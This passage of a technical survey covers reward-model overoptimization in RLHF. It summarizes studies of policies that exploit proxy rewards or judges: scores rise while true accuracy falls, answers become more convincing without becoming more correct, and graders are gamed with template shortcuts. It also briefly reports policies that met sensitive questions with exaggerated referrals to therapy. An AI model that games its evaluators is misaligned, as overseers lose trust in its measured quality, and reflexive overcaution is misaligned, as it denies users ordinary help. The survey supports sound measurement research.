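Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it. They asked how much a policy can gain if it moves at most K nats from its starting point and the reward model has learned from M comparisons.

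Their mathematical model treats each response's gold score as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two limits follow. A policy that moves at most K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data reveal nothing about any other response. At best, the policy picks the highest-scoring of those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M draws from a bell curve is no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. If only a share p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the combined limit is

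gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, so the achievable gain scales as √min(log M, K). Further optimization stops helping once K exceeds roughly log(pM), because the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use. Extra data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4.

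The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters from the Llama family and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then applied best-of-n to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score achieved at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M.

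The results clearly show that gains grow very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in plain log M accounted for 99.0 percent of the variation for the same proxy. When the researchers added realistic noise to that proxy's training labels by reversing about a third of them, plain log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). Statistical tests did favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Each fit uses ten trained reward models.

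The formula describes the best result anyone could get from the data. It levels off at high K. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell instead, because a policy that keeps following a flawed proxy can end up well below that limit. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

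### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

The peaks and gaps in these experiments appear only after optimization, which takes a lot of compute. A more common check, which takes less, is to measure how often a reward model agrees with the gold model on a fixed set of pairs. Wen and colleagues tested how well this accuracy predicts the policy's performance after optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

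Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which the ranking by accuracy mostly reversed. Their reward models, which they call judges, read two short stories and write a verdict on which is better instead of giving scores. For the gold model, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then used it to label more pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some of these judges gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the gold model's answers. Others wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold model's verdict.

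On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies. A policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like that one. The team compared the policies at many stages of training by converting the gold model's verdicts on their stories into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

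In seven of eight matched settings, all but one with the smallest policy, the less accurate answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. In five of the eight, a 95 percent interval for the difference lay above zero. Those intervals reflect only the resampling of recorded comparisons, not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method and output format, so the experiment doesn't establish that written reasoning caused the lower ratings.

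Training with a reasoning judge could produce a worse policy as the judge became more accurate. One version agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of human-written pairs and a later version of the same judge agreed on 82.3 percent, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better.

Accuracy on a fixed set counts all of a reward model's errors equally, but errors affect training only if they occur on responses the policy writes, and some change the policy more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward improves. It proves that some are harmful, others make almost no difference, and a few make the true reward improve faster than training on it directly would.

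A reward model that trains policies badly could still be a fair judge of a policy that someone else trained. The more worrying result for judging comes from one training run with a reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two rating scales have different zero points, so only the directions of change can be compared.

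### How far to trust the gold model

All of these experiments treat the gold model's judgments as correct. Their results apply to human preferences only if the gold model judges an optimized policy's outputs roughly as people would.

Raychev and colleagues checked their gold model on 1,000 held-out pairs of Reddit stories written by people, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of them. This figure doesn't directly measure the model's accuracy on stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge, and those stories can be very different. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak shared the same opening line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a policy has written the same opening hundreds of times, which would be obvious to someone reading the whole collection.

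The researchers therefore used a much larger Qwen3 model as another judge to compare the peak policies from two of the settings. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 63 percent. They won 17 of 40 in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. Eighty comparisons are too few to confirm or overturn the gold model's ranking. The new judge also belonged to the same model family as the gold model, so even a clear result would have been only partly independent evidence.

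Errors that the gold model and the proxy share are the hardest to detect, because they cancel in the subtraction. Write h for the score people would give a response. Let s be the error that both models make, and let u and v be the additional errors of the proxy and the gold model. The measured error is then

(h + s + u) − (h + s + v) = u − v.

Suppose both models overrate a confident tone by 0.4 points, and the proxy also overrates length by 0.3. On a long, confident response, the proxy's measured error is 0.3, but its score is 0.7 points too high by human standards. Errors that only the gold model makes also distort the measurement and can make the proxy look worse than it is. If the gold model underrates an unfamiliar format by 0.2 points and the proxy scores it correctly, the proxy's measured error is still 0.2.

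The proxy and gold models are likely to share errors, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones, and models with similar pretraining tend to make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. They also note that their setup leaves out any gap between what human labelers choose and what they want.

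People can check a stand-in judge directly on a policy's outputs. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used GPT-5-nano to compare a policy's responses with reference responses, and two authors independently labeled 200 of the same pairs. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75 percent of the time and with the other author 78 percent of the time, so by that standard the model was nearly as good as another person. But the 200 pairs came from all stages of training, so the overall figure could hide a drop in agreement toward the end, when the policy's responses were probably least familiar.

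Another option is to replace the gold model with people altogether. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. In most of their tests one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other people's average as the truth. In another, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. They prove that when optimization is gentle, the gain in human ratings is approximately

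A√KL + B × KL.

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the rated items and used them to predict the gain on the other 70 percent. The predictions were more accurate than those from A alone, so the early part of the formula fits real human ratings.

The human ratings go only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, which is too little optimization to test the downturn. Even best-of-2 sampling moves the policy 0.19 nats. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain at 0.10 nats is 0.316 − 0.025 = 0.291, so the β term, which later causes the fall, has removed only 8 percent of the gain.

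### One model to train the policy, another to measure it

Developers can use part of the gold design without a larger model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human comparison data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against a reward model trained on one half and scored them throughout training with reward models trained on the other. This needed no new labels, and both sets of reward models learned from human judgments rather than another model's. The researchers ran the test at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

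The training and measuring models agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, with the training model giving the policy a higher average score. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy had begun to exploit the training model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

This test catches errors that come from the comparisons in one half of the data. If a few odd labels led the training model to reward some phrase, the measuring model was probably not trained on them. The test misses errors that come from how the whole dataset was collected, because they affect both models. Bai and colleagues had such a problem earlier in the project. Many of their policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness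 data, workers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what an excellent answer looked like. Splitting those data would have left both halves with few examples of excellent answers.

Bai and colleagues therefore call the split test inconclusive and describe a more rigorous one, in which people compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that failures in training and in evaluation will be correlated if both rely on human approval.

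Using a measuring model from another developer can reduce the overlap. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy written lists of criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini checked the criteria at every step. Every 20 steps, they also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost about 20 times as much, so they didn't use it for training. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

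Claude may have been too strict or too lenient. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias can't explain the pattern, because it would move Claude's whole curve up or down without bending it.

But the bias may change, because as the policy's answers change, they may become unfamiliar to the measuring model too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves alone can't rule this out. They also examined which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as satisfied and how the policy's writing changed. Both suggested that the policy had learned template-like shortcuts, which supports Claude's judgment that the answers had become worse.

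## Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs with checkable answers

Math and programming tasks provide a more reliable standard than a gold reward model. A short script can check each response against an answer key or a set of tests, so researchers can compare the reward model's scores with the script's results while the policy is still changing.

### Accuracy depends on the responses

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution D over pairs of responses to a prompt x. It is the probability that the reward model and the reference standard put a random pair {y, y′} from D in the same order:

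acc(x, D) = P( sign[r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)] = sign[r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)] ).

A reward model's accuracy depends on the distribution of answer pairs it is tested on. Suppose it orders 90 percent of easy pairs correctly, where one answer is careless and the other careful, but only 60 percent of hard pairs, where both are careful. On a benchmark where 80 percent of the pairs are easy, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. If a well-trained policy writes careless answers so rarely that only 10 percent of its pairs are easy, the reward model's accuracy on that policy's outputs is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63 percent.

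Razin and colleagues measured a difference of this kind. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses come from many models, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's pairs and pairs written by the policy they planned to train.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
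|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model with the best accuracy on the dataset's pairs had the worst accuracy on the policy's, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

The prompts are the same in both columns, so the table isolates response shift, as one of LeVine and colleagues' 2023 translation tests did. Unlike in that test, a policy wrote the unfamiliar responses. It wrote them before training, so even the right-hand column may be out of date once training changes the policy.

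### Labeling every response during training

With an answer key, researchers can keep measuring the reward model's accuracy as the policy changes. The 25,600 labeled answers in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* came from 100 training steps. At each step, the policy wrote 8 answers to each of 32 math problems, and a script extracted each final answer, compared it with the key and logged the result. These results did not count toward the reward, so the policy learned only from the judge's scores. For programming tasks, researchers can do the same with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs.

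If a correct response counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the policy's true value V is the share of its responses that are correct. The average reward-model error E, called the reward-truth gap, is the average score minus that share. It is positive when the reward model overrates the policy.

Because opposite errors cancel in the gap, researchers also compute the calibration error. They group responses with similar scores, often into ten bins, and compare score with accuracy inside each bin:

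calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of responses in the bin and N is the total. Suppose half the responses score 0.9 and 80 percent of them are correct, while the other half score 0.3 and 40 percent of them are correct. The gap is zero, but the calibration error is 0.1. The calibration error is never smaller than the size of the gap. A judge that gave every response a score equal to the policy's overall accuracy would have no calibration error, but its scores would not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report how often a random correct response outscores a random wrong one.

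A common measure for judges that only accept or reject responses is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts. It equals one minus the sensitivity, which is the share of wrong responses that the judge flags.

Two experiments from 2026 used these measures and got very different results. In both, the judge was a language model that rated correctness rather than a reward model trained on human preferences. Like a reward model, it scored responses without seeing the answer key, but the results may not carry over exactly.

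### A judge that stayed close to the truth

The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a model with about 26 billion parameters, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and adapted to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The researchers asked it whether each final answer was correct, presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results. They adjusted these probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze the judge and both parameters. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

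For comparison, they trained a second policy with a judge that used the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

| Measured on the policy's own answers | Adapted judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Reward-truth gap | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Correct answer outscores wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |

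Both judges were a little too strict. The most important result for monitoring a policy is that the adapted judge's gap varied by no more than 0.02 over the whole run. If E hardly changes, a change in the average score comes almost entirely from a change in the policy.

The policy's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. A policy trained on the answer key itself reached 76.9 percent, and its average answer grew to 1,049 tokens, so the extra length was probably useful reasoning rather than a way of exploiting a judge that favors long answers.

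The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the policy on only the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed. The same frozen judge gave the new copy's answers an average score of 0.28, but only 17 percent were correct. The gap between score and accuracy had gone from about −0.05 to +0.11. Adding 0.05 to the score, as the old correction required, would have given an estimated accuracy of 33 percent, nearly twice the real figure. The judge still scored a correct answer above a wrong one 89 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the calibration data, which were of mixed difficulty, whereas 83 percent of the answers in this run were wrong.

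So a stable gap on one kind of prompt doesn't guarantee the same gap on another. The gap was also shown to be stable in only one run with one small policy, and the judge was about 15 times larger than that policy.

### A judge that training fooled

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The model answered grade-school math questions and then judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Training made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for written reasoning, and determined which answers were correct by checking for exact matches with the key.

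Zhou ran the experiment with five random seeds and tested each on 256 new questions. The last column gives the false-positive rate of a second judge, Qwen3-4B, which Zhou used on three of the runs.

| Seed | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy | Reward-truth gap | Second judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.41 → 0.58 | 0.345 → 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.41 → 0.63 | 0.345 → 0.638 |
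| 2 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.345 → 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | 0.41 → 0.56 | not measured |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | 0.41 → 0.40 | not measured |

On seed 0, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 percentage points while accuracy fell by less than one. Seeds 1 and 3 showed the same pattern. On seeds 2 and 4, the pass rate fell slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The same settings therefore produced a large false improvement in three of the five runs, and a developer who ran only seed 4 would have concluded that the procedure was safe.

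Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient. But on seeds 0 and 1, the second judge, which had no part in the training, also accepted far more of the wrong answers afterward, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing. On seed 2, neither judge was fooled.

In a control experiment with Qwen policies, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap moved by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts. Selecting outputs by the judge's rating can have a similar effect without any training. When a small Qwen model judged 16 of its own programs per problem, the gap was 0.20 for a randomly chosen program and 0.588 for the one it rated highest, although the share passing the hidden tests rose only from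 27 to 29 percent.

For a judge that accepts or rejects, the gap follows from the policy's accuracy a and the judge's two error rates:

gap = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected).

A policy with accuracy a can be overrated by at most 1 − a. That limit is 0.10 for a policy that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.80 for one that is right 20 percent of the time. When Zhou let Qwen policies reason in writing, the policies started at 76 to 88 percent accuracy and were overrated by only 0.09 to 0.13 after training.

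Low accuracy allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. On the hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 83 percent of the answers were wrong, yet the gap was 0.11. The judge in that experiment rated only 9 to 10 percent of wrong answers as probably correct, while the Gemma judge accepted 54 percent of wrong answers before any training. Zhou suggests ranking setups by risk by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. That gives about 0.41 for the Gemma runs and, on the figures above, about 0.08 for the hard-problem run. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two experiments also differ in the judge's size relative to the policy, the training method and how the judge reaches its verdict.

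The last of these can matter a great deal. Zhou had the second judge solve each problem itself, without seeing the policy's answer, and accept only if the two answers matched. On the same answers from seeds 0 and 1, its false-positive rate fell from more than 60 percent to between 0.5 and 1 percent. This works because the judge can solve 93 percent of these questions alone, so its own answers are a reliable key. A weaker solver's answers are less reliable. On the programming task, making a judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

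### What a fixed benchmark can predict

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, where the responses come from models other than the policy. They don't record whether each of the policy's own responses is correct.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to bring such a benchmark closer to what happens in training. Their benchmark, PPE, includes 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, math, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses sampled from one of four models, for a total of 81,760 responses. The original test's checker labels each response as correct or incorrect.

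When the responses are sampled from one model, their errors are ones the model made naturally. Some other benchmarks create wrong answers by altering good ones, which can leave clues unrelated to quality. Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the responses were correct, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question may come with nonsensical reasoning.

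With 32 responses per prompt, Frick and colleagues could also measure how a reward model's accuracy changes as optimization increases. For every K from 1 to 32, they took the response each reward model scored highest among K responses and plotted how often it was correct. A good reward model's curve rises, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer. On the programming test, many curves showed overoptimization, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an incorrect response that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-32 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, so the test covers only moderate optimization.

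Wen and colleagues also tested ways to strengthen the weak correlation they had found between benchmark accuracy and policy quality. When they replaced the benchmark's responses with ones from the starting policy, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n but rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly in both cases. Rewriting the test prompts so that they no longer matched the prompts used to evaluate the policy weakened the correlation for reinforcement learning.

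The result about the starting policy's responses seems to conflict with the table from Razin and colleagues, where the source of the responses reversed the ranking, probably because the two teams made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped different shares of the training labels, which probably makes a reward model less accurate on all responses, so any set of responses shows the loss. Razin and colleagues varied the training responses, which made each reward model accurate on different kinds of responses. Commercial and open reward models also differ in their training data, so the situation in Razin and colleagues' experiment is probably more common.

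Wen and colleagues found that calibration error was only weakly correlated with policy quality (0.17 and 0.06). This makes sense for training, which depends on how responses to the same prompt compare. Calibration still matters when judging a policy, because reading an average score of 0.7 as a 70 percent success rate assumes the scores are calibrated.

In April 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reported a larger comparison, with 13 public reward models and four starting policies. Accuracy on examples from the policy's training set had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the policy's improvement, and the correlation was negative for some policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a widely used general benchmark, predicted improvement much less well, with negative correlations across the policies. These tests again used a gold reward model as the ground truth. Frick and colleagues had people vote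 on the trained policies' answers instead, and likewise found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies.

A single accuracy figure can reveal little about how a reward model will affect a particular policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, one of the 13 reward models, ordered 82.8 percent of the training-set pairs correctly. It produced the largest improvement of all 13 when used to train OLMo-2-1B, but it lowered the gold score by 1.9 points when used to train Llama-3.2-1B. Each of the other 12 raised Llama's score by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to those of its starting version in only 0.9 percent of comparisons. The accuracy figure was the same for both policies because it was measured on the same pairs, which neither policy had written.

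### Errors in the key and tasks without one

Checking against known answers or tests also produces errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that math checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning counts as a success, and that unit tests are always incomplete, so a program with a bug can pass. A checker can also misread a correct answer, for example by rejecting "0.5" when the key lists "1/2" or by failing to find the final answer in an unusual layout.

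Zhou reports that an exact-match checker had trouble on harder problems. Mistral's Ministral-3-8B model wrote 480 answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The checker couldn't parse a final answer in 31.9 percent of the responses, and 21 percent hit the length limit. The first figure shows how many verdicts can depend on a formatting rule, but it isn't the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, because many of those responses were presumably wrong or unfinished. On the 300 responses without either problem, the judge's reward-truth gap was 0.143. If all the others are counted as both wrong and rejected by the judge, the gap shrinks to 0.090.

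When the checker rejects correct answers, the judge looks more generous than it is. Suppose a policy is right 80 percent of the time and the checker rejects one in ten of its correct answers. The measured accuracy is 72 percent, so a judge whose average score is exactly right appears to overrate the policy by 0.08. False rejections can't explain the Gemma results. Even if the checker had rejected a fifth of the correct answers on seed 0, the true accuracy after training would have been 29 percent, while the judge passed 81 percent. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge was too strict on the full problem set, and false rejections would mean it was even stricter than measured.

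A more basic limit is that answer keys exist for few of the qualities people want from a policy, and the others have to be checked against human labels. A reward model's accuracy doesn't carry over reliably even from one checkable task to another, so its accuracy on checkable tasks may not indicate its accuracy on the rest. In tests by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct answer in 73 percent of math pairs but only 44 percent of programming pairs, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

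## What agreement and disagreement among reward models show

When a task has no answer key, developers can still combine or compare the scores of an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. The average may be more accurate than any one score, and a wide spread may mean that the scores are unreliable. Both benefits depend on the models making different mistakes.

### Building an ensemble

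Varying the fine-tuning is the way to get different models that takes the least compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons. They varied only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also gave each model its own random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues decided against giving their models less data because it made each one worse.

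Varying the pretraining takes much more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different seeds to vary each model's starting weights and sample of training text. Developers can also combine finished models from different companies.

The scores have to be on one scale before they are compared, because differences between the models' constants C(x) would otherwise look like disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants with a training penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, includes the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that is often overlooked. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead subtract each model's average score on separate calibration data and divide by a scale factor. They show that this may leave offsets on particular prompts,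 which then count as disagreement.

### Mean, minimum and mean minus spread

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, five models score three answers to one prompt, and the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
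|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 5.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Overrated by all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the one that a single model overrates higher, while the other two rules rank the sound one higher. The minimum avoids this error as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

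The cautious rules were designed for training, where a score that is too low does less harm than one that is too high, but they can mislead someone judging a policy. Suppose five models have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. The lowest of their five scores is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. If the standard deviation of the errors grows from 0.2 on familiar prompts to 0.5 on new ones, the average minimum falls by 0.35 even if the policy does equally well on both. The variance penalty also lowers the score when the models disagree more, which can make the policy look worse than it is. For judging a policy, it is safer to report the mean and the spread separately.

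Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. They treat the score of a response as a random quantity r with a distribution of plausible values. An imaginary adversary may replace that distribution with a more pessimistic one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst average score the adversary can bring about, with the cost included, is

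−β × log E[e^(−r/β)].

The formula approaches the mean of r as β grows, because the penalty for changing the distribution becomes too large, and it approaches the minimum as β goes to zero. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula is exactly μ − s²/(2β).

The second answer's scores are far from a bell curve. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.7, but the variance rule gives 1.2, lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that nothing in the ensemble can justify a value that low.

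They name two requirements for using such a formula. The reward model has to produce a real distribution of scores, which an ordinary one does not. The variance of that distribution also has to be calibrated, so that it is large where the model is likely to be wrong for lack of data. Standard training on comparisons makes calibration harder, because a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference are both recorded as a win. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the strength of each preference and training with a scoring rule that uses it.

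Small ensembles give poor estimates of variance. The relative error of a variance estimated from the scores of k models is about √(2/(k − 1)), or 71 percent for five models. The variance for a single response is therefore a rough estimate, but averaging it over many responses reduces the noise.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Some methods estimate uncertainty without training several full models. A Bayesian last layer starts from the list of numbers z with which a language model represents a prompt and response. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Instead of keeping only the best weights, the method keeps a bell curve of plausible weights, which gives every score its own standard deviation. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, this is

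u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the method holds the weights near zero before it uses any data. Suppose z has two features, λ is 1, and each training pair differs by 1 in a single feature. If 100 pairs differ in the first feature and one pair differs in the second, a response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 1/√101, about 0.10, and a response with only the second has an uncertainty of 1/√2, about 0.71.

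The uncertainty estimate is high for features that the comparisons rarely tested, but it doesn't reflect differences that the representation leaves out. It is also low for a misleading pattern that appears in thousands of comparisons, such as people favoring longer answers, because the method has plenty of data on that feature.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the same idea after ordinary training, to a small set of added weights spread through the network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the score in best-of-n selection, so that unfamiliar responses are less likely to be chosen.

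*RewardUQ* compares four methods: a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that change the language model's own layers, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and records how the score varies. Each method gives a score with an interval around it. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Methods rank higher if they are often confident when right and seldom when wrong.

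The Bayesian last layer came first in most settings, but it fell behind the small scoring networks when the training data were UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

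All these results come from RewardBench, a fixed set of response pairs. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which method would give the best warning as a policy's responses become less familiar.

### What disagreement can measure

Let e₁, …, e_k be the errors of k reward models on a response. Suppose each error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

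(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If each of n reward models has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. With five models and independent errors, this is 0.2σ², so averaging removes four-fifths of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.68σ². Adding models shrinks only the second term, so at that correlation no number of models can bring the variance below 0.6σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem on how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces the exploitation of their errors. Averaging can remove only errors that vary between runs, so a mistake that every run makes will remain.

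Now let D be the disagreement on a response, meaning the variance of the k scores around their own average. The response's true score is the same for every model, so it cancels, and D depends only on how the errors differ. Its expected value is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (k − 1)/k.

This and the variance of the average error add up to σ². For five models:

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
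|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.3 | 0.44σ² | 0.56σ² |
| 0.6 | 0.68σ² | 0.32σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

If the individual errors stay the same size, the average becomes less accurate down the table even as the models agree more. In practice, the size of those errors (σ²) often also grows on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement and error can rise together.

A similar identity holds for every single response, with no assumptions about variances or correlations:

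average of the squared errors = (error of the average score)² + D.

The squared errors must therefore average at least D. In the earlier example, D is 1.96 for the answer that one model overrates, so the five models' root-mean-square error on that answer is at least √1.96 = 1.4 points, whatever its true score is. If the scores are on one scale, disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. A small D doesn't show whether the scores are accurate, because the first term can be any size. The answer that all five models overrate has a D of 0.004, and D would be the same if its score of 3.0 were correct.

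Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate true quality from error shared by all the models. Raising the assumed true quality of some responses by any amount and lowering every model's error on them by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. For example, five scores of 3 for a confident answer are consistent with a true quality of 3 and no error, or with a true quality of 1 and every model scoring 2 points too high. The identity S = V + E left the same ambiguity for a single model's average, and adding more models doesn't remove it.

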